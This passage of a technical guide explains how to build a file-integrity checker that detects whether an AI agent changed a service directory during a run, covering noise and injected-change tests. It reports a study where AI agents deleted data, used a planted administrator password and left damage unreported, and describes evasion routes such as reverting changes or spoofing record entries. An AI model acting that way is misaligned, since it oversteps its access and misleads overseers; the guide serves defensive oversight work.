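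- `relay.conf` holds the settings and has mode 0644.
- `relay-2.4` is the program. It has mode 0755 and the file capability CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, which lets it accept connections on port numbers below 1024.
- `relay` is a symbolic link to `relay-2.4`. The machine starts the service through this link.
- `relay.log` is a growing log with mode 0640. It belongs to the service's own account.

### Assigning each attribute to a class

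The table below classifies each attribute as state, evidence or ignored. The checker ignores attributes that change too easily or that another attribute already covers. A dash means the attribute doesn't apply.

| Attribute | Directory | `relay.conf` | `relay-2.4` | `relay` (link) | `relay.log` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File type | state | state | state | state | state |
| Owner and group | state | state | state | state | state |
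| Mode | state | state | state | ignored | state |
| ACL | state | state | state | – | state |
| SELinux label, other extended attributes | state | state | state | state | state |
| File capabilities | – | state | state | – | state |
| Immutable, append-only, no-dump and verity flags | state | state | state | – | state |
| Contents | state (list of names) | state (hash) | state (hash) | state (link text) | state (hash of the old bytes) |
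| Link count | ignored | state | state | ignored | state |
| Inode number | evidence | evidence | evidence | evidence | evidence |
| ctime | evidence | evidence | evidence | evidence | ignored |
| mtime | evidence | evidence | evidence | ignored | ignored |
| Size, block count, atime | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The checker also records the type, mode, owner, group and ACL of `/srv` and `/` as state attributes, because a change to them could let someone replace the whole directory. AIDE's suggested groups are a useful first draft for such a table, though they don't separate state from evidence.

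The log needs the most exceptions, because each new line changes its size, mtime and ctime. As with AIDE's `growing` attribute, the checker compares only the bytes the log contained when the baseline was taken. The check fails if those bytes have changed or the log has shrunk. Without the ctime, the fingerprint does not show a change to the log's mode that somebody later reversed.

The inode number of `relay.conf` is worth keeping here only because nobody should edit the file during the run.

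### Recording the values

The following pseudocode records one path. In it, `n` is the number of bytes to hash, which is the baseline size for the log and the current size for every other file.

```
record(path, n):
    info = lstat(path)
    if the error is "no such file":  return ABSENT
    if there is any other error:     return UNREADABLE
    r = type, mode, uid, gid, link count, inode, mtime, ctime from info

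    for name in sort(llistxattr(path)):
        r[name] = lgetxattr(path, name)
    r[flags] = the four inode flags, where they apply

    if type is link:       r[content] = readlink(path)
    if type is directory:  r[content] = sort(list of names)
    if type is file:       r[content] = SHA-256 of the first n bytes

    if lstat(path).ctime differs from info.ctime:  start again
    return r
```

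If a later call fails, the checker stores UNREADABLE for that attribute and carries on. It skips the final `lstat` test for the log, which may grow while the checker reads it.

`llistxattr` and `lgetxattr` read a symbolic link's own extended attributes, whereas `listxattr` and `getxattr` follow the link. The checker should open regular files with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which makes the call fail if a symbolic link has replaced the file since the first `lstat`.

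The checker stores the owner and group as numbers, not names. It sorts the extended attributes because the kernel may not list them in the same order each time. It sorts them by byte value because alphabetical order can depend on the machine's language settings.

**Encoding.** Joining names and values without marking where each one ends can make two different files look the same. Suppose one file has an attribute `user.a` with the value `bc`, and another has `user.ab` with the value `c`. Both give `user.abc`. Writing the length before each field removes the ambiguity:

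```
6:user.a2:bc
7:user.ab1:c
```

Separating the fields with line breaks wouldn't be safe, because a Linux file name can contain a line break. An agent could create a file whose name looks like a second, harmless entry in the record.

**Missing and unreadable values.** Suppose the checker runs under its own account without root access and can't read `relay.conf`, which has mode 0600. If it stores an empty value before and after the run, the two values match even if the agent has changed the file. The checker should instead record UNREADABLE, which should never count as a match, even with another UNREADABLE. If UNREADABLE appears in the baseline, the administrator should fix the checker's access before starting the agent.

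The opposite mistake causes a false report of deletion. If somebody changes `/srv/relay` from 0755 to 0700, the checker can no longer enter it, and `lstat` fails for all four entries. They still exist, so the checker should report that it couldn't read them.

The checker should read a file's metadata before its contents. It has to know the file's type before opening it, because reading a named pipe can wait forever. If it hashes the contents first and somebody edits `relay.conf` during the baseline, it can record the hash of the old text with the new ctime. The next comparison then shows changed contents, and the checker attributes to the agent an edit made before the agent's run. The final `lstat` detects this kind of overlap. A trap file is an exception to this order because its atime matters and hashing can change it.

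The second recording has to hash the old part of the log while the log is still available. If it contains only a hash of the whole, longer log, comparing the two saved fingerprints later can't show whether the old part changed. AIDE has the same limitation and ignores its `growing` exception for hashes when it compares two stored databases.

### Keeping one value per attribute

If the checker hashed a file's whole record into one number, a mismatch wouldn't show whether a state attribute or an evidence attribute had changed, so the checker couldn't apply the table above.

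Separate values show more than a combined hash does, as an example in AIDE's manual illustrates. In a report on `/var/lib/apt/extended_states`, the mode changed from `-rw-r--r--` to `-rw-------`, and the owner from 0 to 106. An administrator can see that other users have lost access to the file and that root no longer owns it. With combined hashes, the administrator would see only two unrelated strings of 64 digits.

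For the same reason, short attributes such as the mode should stay as plain values. A separate hash of the mode would show that it had changed, but not whether access had become wider or narrower.

A combined hash is still useful for protecting the baseline. The administrator can hash the entire encoded baseline, store the hash on another machine, and check the baseline against it before the comparison. By default, AIDE's reports include hashes of its database files, which can serve this purpose.

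### Measuring noise

To measure noise, the administrator runs the whole procedure without any misconduct. In idle runs, the agent's software starts, waits for as long as a normal task takes, and stops. In permitted runs, the agent does ordinary work within the rules. Idle runs show which differences come from the machine, and permitted runs add those that come from the agent's tools.

After each run, the checker counts differences separately for each attribute and file. Here are invented results for `/srv/relay`:

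| Difference | In 20 idle runs | In 20 permitted runs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ctime of `relay-2.4` | 2 | 1 | A backup program restored the atime |
| Inode number and old bytes of `relay.log`, list of names | 1 | 0 | `logrotate` renamed the log |
| mtime and ctime of the directory | 3 | 15 | See below |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | – |

The backup and the log rotation can wait until the agent has finished, so neither is a reason to drop an attribute from the fingerprint. They also explain the directory's three differences in the idle runs, if the backup restores the directory's atime. In the permitted runs, the agent often saved a filtered copy of the log in the directory and then deleted it. This is harmless but breaks a rule against any change. Starting the agent in a different directory would probably prevent this, and the administrator could then repeat the runs to check.

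Removing an attribute from the mask should be the last resort. It is justified if the cause is harmless, the administrator can't prevent it, and another attribute covers most of what would be lost.

Twenty clean runs are reassuring but don't prove much, because they are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 14%. To rule out a rate above $p$ at 95% confidence, an administrator needs $n$ clean runs, where

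$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

That takes 59 runs for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%, provided the runs are independent. At half an hour each, 299 idle runs take a little over six days, but they can run unattended.

### Why small rates matter with many files

A rate that seems negligible for one file can make a fingerprint of a large directory useless. As a hypothetical example, let the fingerprint cover $N$ = 2,000 files, and let each have an independent chance $p$ of a harmless ctime change during a run. The expected number of alarms is $Np$, and the chance of a run without any is

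$$(1-p)^N$$

| Chance per file | Expected alarms per run | Runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | about 1 in 540 million |
| 0.1% | 2 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 98% |

If each path had a 1% chance of a ctime difference per run, an administrator would have 20 differences to explain after a typical run and would almost never see a clean one. At 0.001%, there would be one alarm in about 50 runs, which is few enough to investigate. Protecting fewer paths also reduces noise. Even at 1%, a fingerprint of only `/srv/relay` and its four entries would be clean in 95% of runs.

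The assumption of independence is often wrong. Suppose a backup program changes all 2,000 ctimes at once, and one run in 100 coincides with a backup. The average is again 20 alarms per run, but 99% of runs are clean, and the alarms in the other 1% all have the same cause. An administrator should therefore count both the alarms and the runs in which they occur. If most alarms come from a few runs, a scheduled job is the first cause to look for.

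### Measuring coverage with injected changes

To measure coverage, the administrator makes one known change after the baseline and checks that the fingerprint detects it. The test is limited to one change because a second could hide a gap. For example, a test that changes both the mode and the ACL will produce an alarm even if the checker can't read ACLs.

The table gives nine tests for `/srv/relay`. The agent's account runs `chmod` and `ln`, and root runs the others.

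| What it tests | Command | State difference | Evidence on that file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | `chmod 666 relay.conf` | Mode | ctime |
| Owner | `chown nobody relay.conf` | Owner | ctime |
| ACL | `setfacl -m u:omar:r relay.log` | ACL | None |
| Label | `chcon -t tmp_t relay.conf` | SELinux label | ctime |
| Capability | `setcap -r relay-2.4` | File capability | ctime |
| Link target | `ln -sf /tmp/relay-2.4 relay` | Link text | ctime, usually inode number |
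| Old log entries | `dd if=/dev/zero of=relay.log bs=1 count=1 conv=notrunc` | Hash of the old bytes | None |
| A change later reverted | `chmod 666 relay.conf; chmod 644 relay.conf` | None | ctime |
| Ordinary logging | `echo test >> relay.log` | None | None |

The ACL test leaves the log's mode at 0640, so a checker that relies on the mode will miss the ACL change. The last row should produce no report. If it produces one, the rule for growing logs doesn't work.

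Each test needs a new baseline. After the `chmod` test, the administrator can restore the mode but not the old ctime, so every later test would show a ctime difference from the first baseline. Comparing the restored state attributes with the original ones confirms that the reset worked.

Most of these tests need to run only once on each machine because their results don't vary between runs. The reverted-change test depends on timing, since a file system with coarse timestamps can give the change and its reversal the same ctime as an earlier change. This test is worth repeating about 100 times, with the file rewritten just before each baseline. If the fingerprint misses any of the changes, a short wait before the baseline should fix it.

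A systematic list of changes helps avoid testing only those that come to mind first. Chen and colleagues crossed the kind of file with the operation and the size of the edit to get 23 combinations. They also matched their attacks to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that includes changes to file and directory permissions. *AuthorityLens* is another source of test cases, with outcomes that include changes to identity and access.

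### How a database study tested its comparison

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models tasks on nine database systems and measured the damage by comparing each system's state before and after. The comparison covered the data, user roles, access control lists, settings and rules for deleting old data. Before the main run, the researchers injected known damage into every system, and the comparison had to detect it.

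This didn't expose every gap. The main measure of damage tracked only marked rows, one in every 50, so an agent could delete unmarked rows from a table without affecting the result. Kaya and colleagues discovered this later by reading transcripts. In 19 of 612 trials of a task about a failing revenue report, agents had deleted unmarked orders.

The researchers had kept detailed records of each trial, so they could recount the damage without repeating the experiment. Under a broader measure, the number of trials with loss rose from 612 to 698, out of 7,344. A file checker that keeps each attribute's value allows the same kind of recount if somebody later decides that an evidence attribute should have been a state attribute.

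Another gap affected only Apache Cassandra. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in the data on each system, and their scoring program was supposed to flag any agent that used it. The program didn't check for the account planted on Cassandra, so it could never flag an agent there, and it missed four of the 24 trials in which an agent used the password. One deliberate login on each system would have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a label test that passes on a machine with SELinux doesn't show whether a checker compiled without SELinux support works.

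The study's read-only tasks also tested the comparison for noise. In 648 trials with default permissions, the agent only had to look something up, and the comparison reported lost rows in one of them. No command in that trial could have caused the loss. Kaya and colleagues think their own test program restarted a busy server, which then loaded an empty data set. Without read-only tasks, this loss would have been harder to distinguish from damage by an agent.

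### What to do when only the ctime differs

Suppose the second recording of `relay.conf` matches the baseline in everything except ctime. The right response depends on what the rule means by "unchanged".

| What the log shows | The final state must match | Nothing may change during the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the file and restored it | Pass, with a note | Fail |
| Only other programs changed the file's metadata | Pass | Pass |
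| The log is missing or incomplete | Pass, with a note | Undecided; repeat the run with logging |

If only the final state matters, a ctime difference never fails the run. If the file contains a secret, the administrator may still want to replace the secret, since another user could have copied it.

If the rule forbids any change, the administrator needs a log that identifies the process. The Linux audit log is usually the best choice. This command logs system calls that involve the directory or anything in it:

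`auditctl -a always,exit -S all -F dir=/srv/relay -k relay`

The administrator has to run it before taking the baseline and can search the results with `ausearch -k relay`. It also logs reads, which produces many entries, but a filter for attribute changes alone may miss calls that only set timestamps. The `chmod` test above and a `touch` command will show whether the log records both kinds of change. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

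If a file's ctime has changed, the administrator has to read every log entry for that file between the two recordings, because the ctime gives only the time of the latest change. Suppose the agent makes `relay.conf` writable by everyone at 10:20 and restores the mode at 10:24, and a backup program resets the file's atime at 10:30. The ctime is then 10:30, which matches the harmless backup entry in the log. An administrator who checked only that entry would miss the agent's two `chmod` calls.

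The audit log is also incomplete, because it records when a file is opened but not each later write. A process that opened `relay.conf` before logging began could therefore write to it without leaving an entry. A trace of all system calls would show those writes. Chen and colleagues combined the audit log with such a trace and three other sources to reconstruct which process made each change, what had started that process and whether the operation succeeded. For one small directory, restarting the service and closing other programs before recording the baseline is simpler.

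Other logs can support the explanation. A backup program's log records when the program ran, and a package manager's log shows upgrades. The agent's command history may contain a `chmod`, but it won't show what a script did internally.

The agent's own account can't establish whether it caused damage. In Kaya and colleagues' main set of trials, at least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable report of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one.
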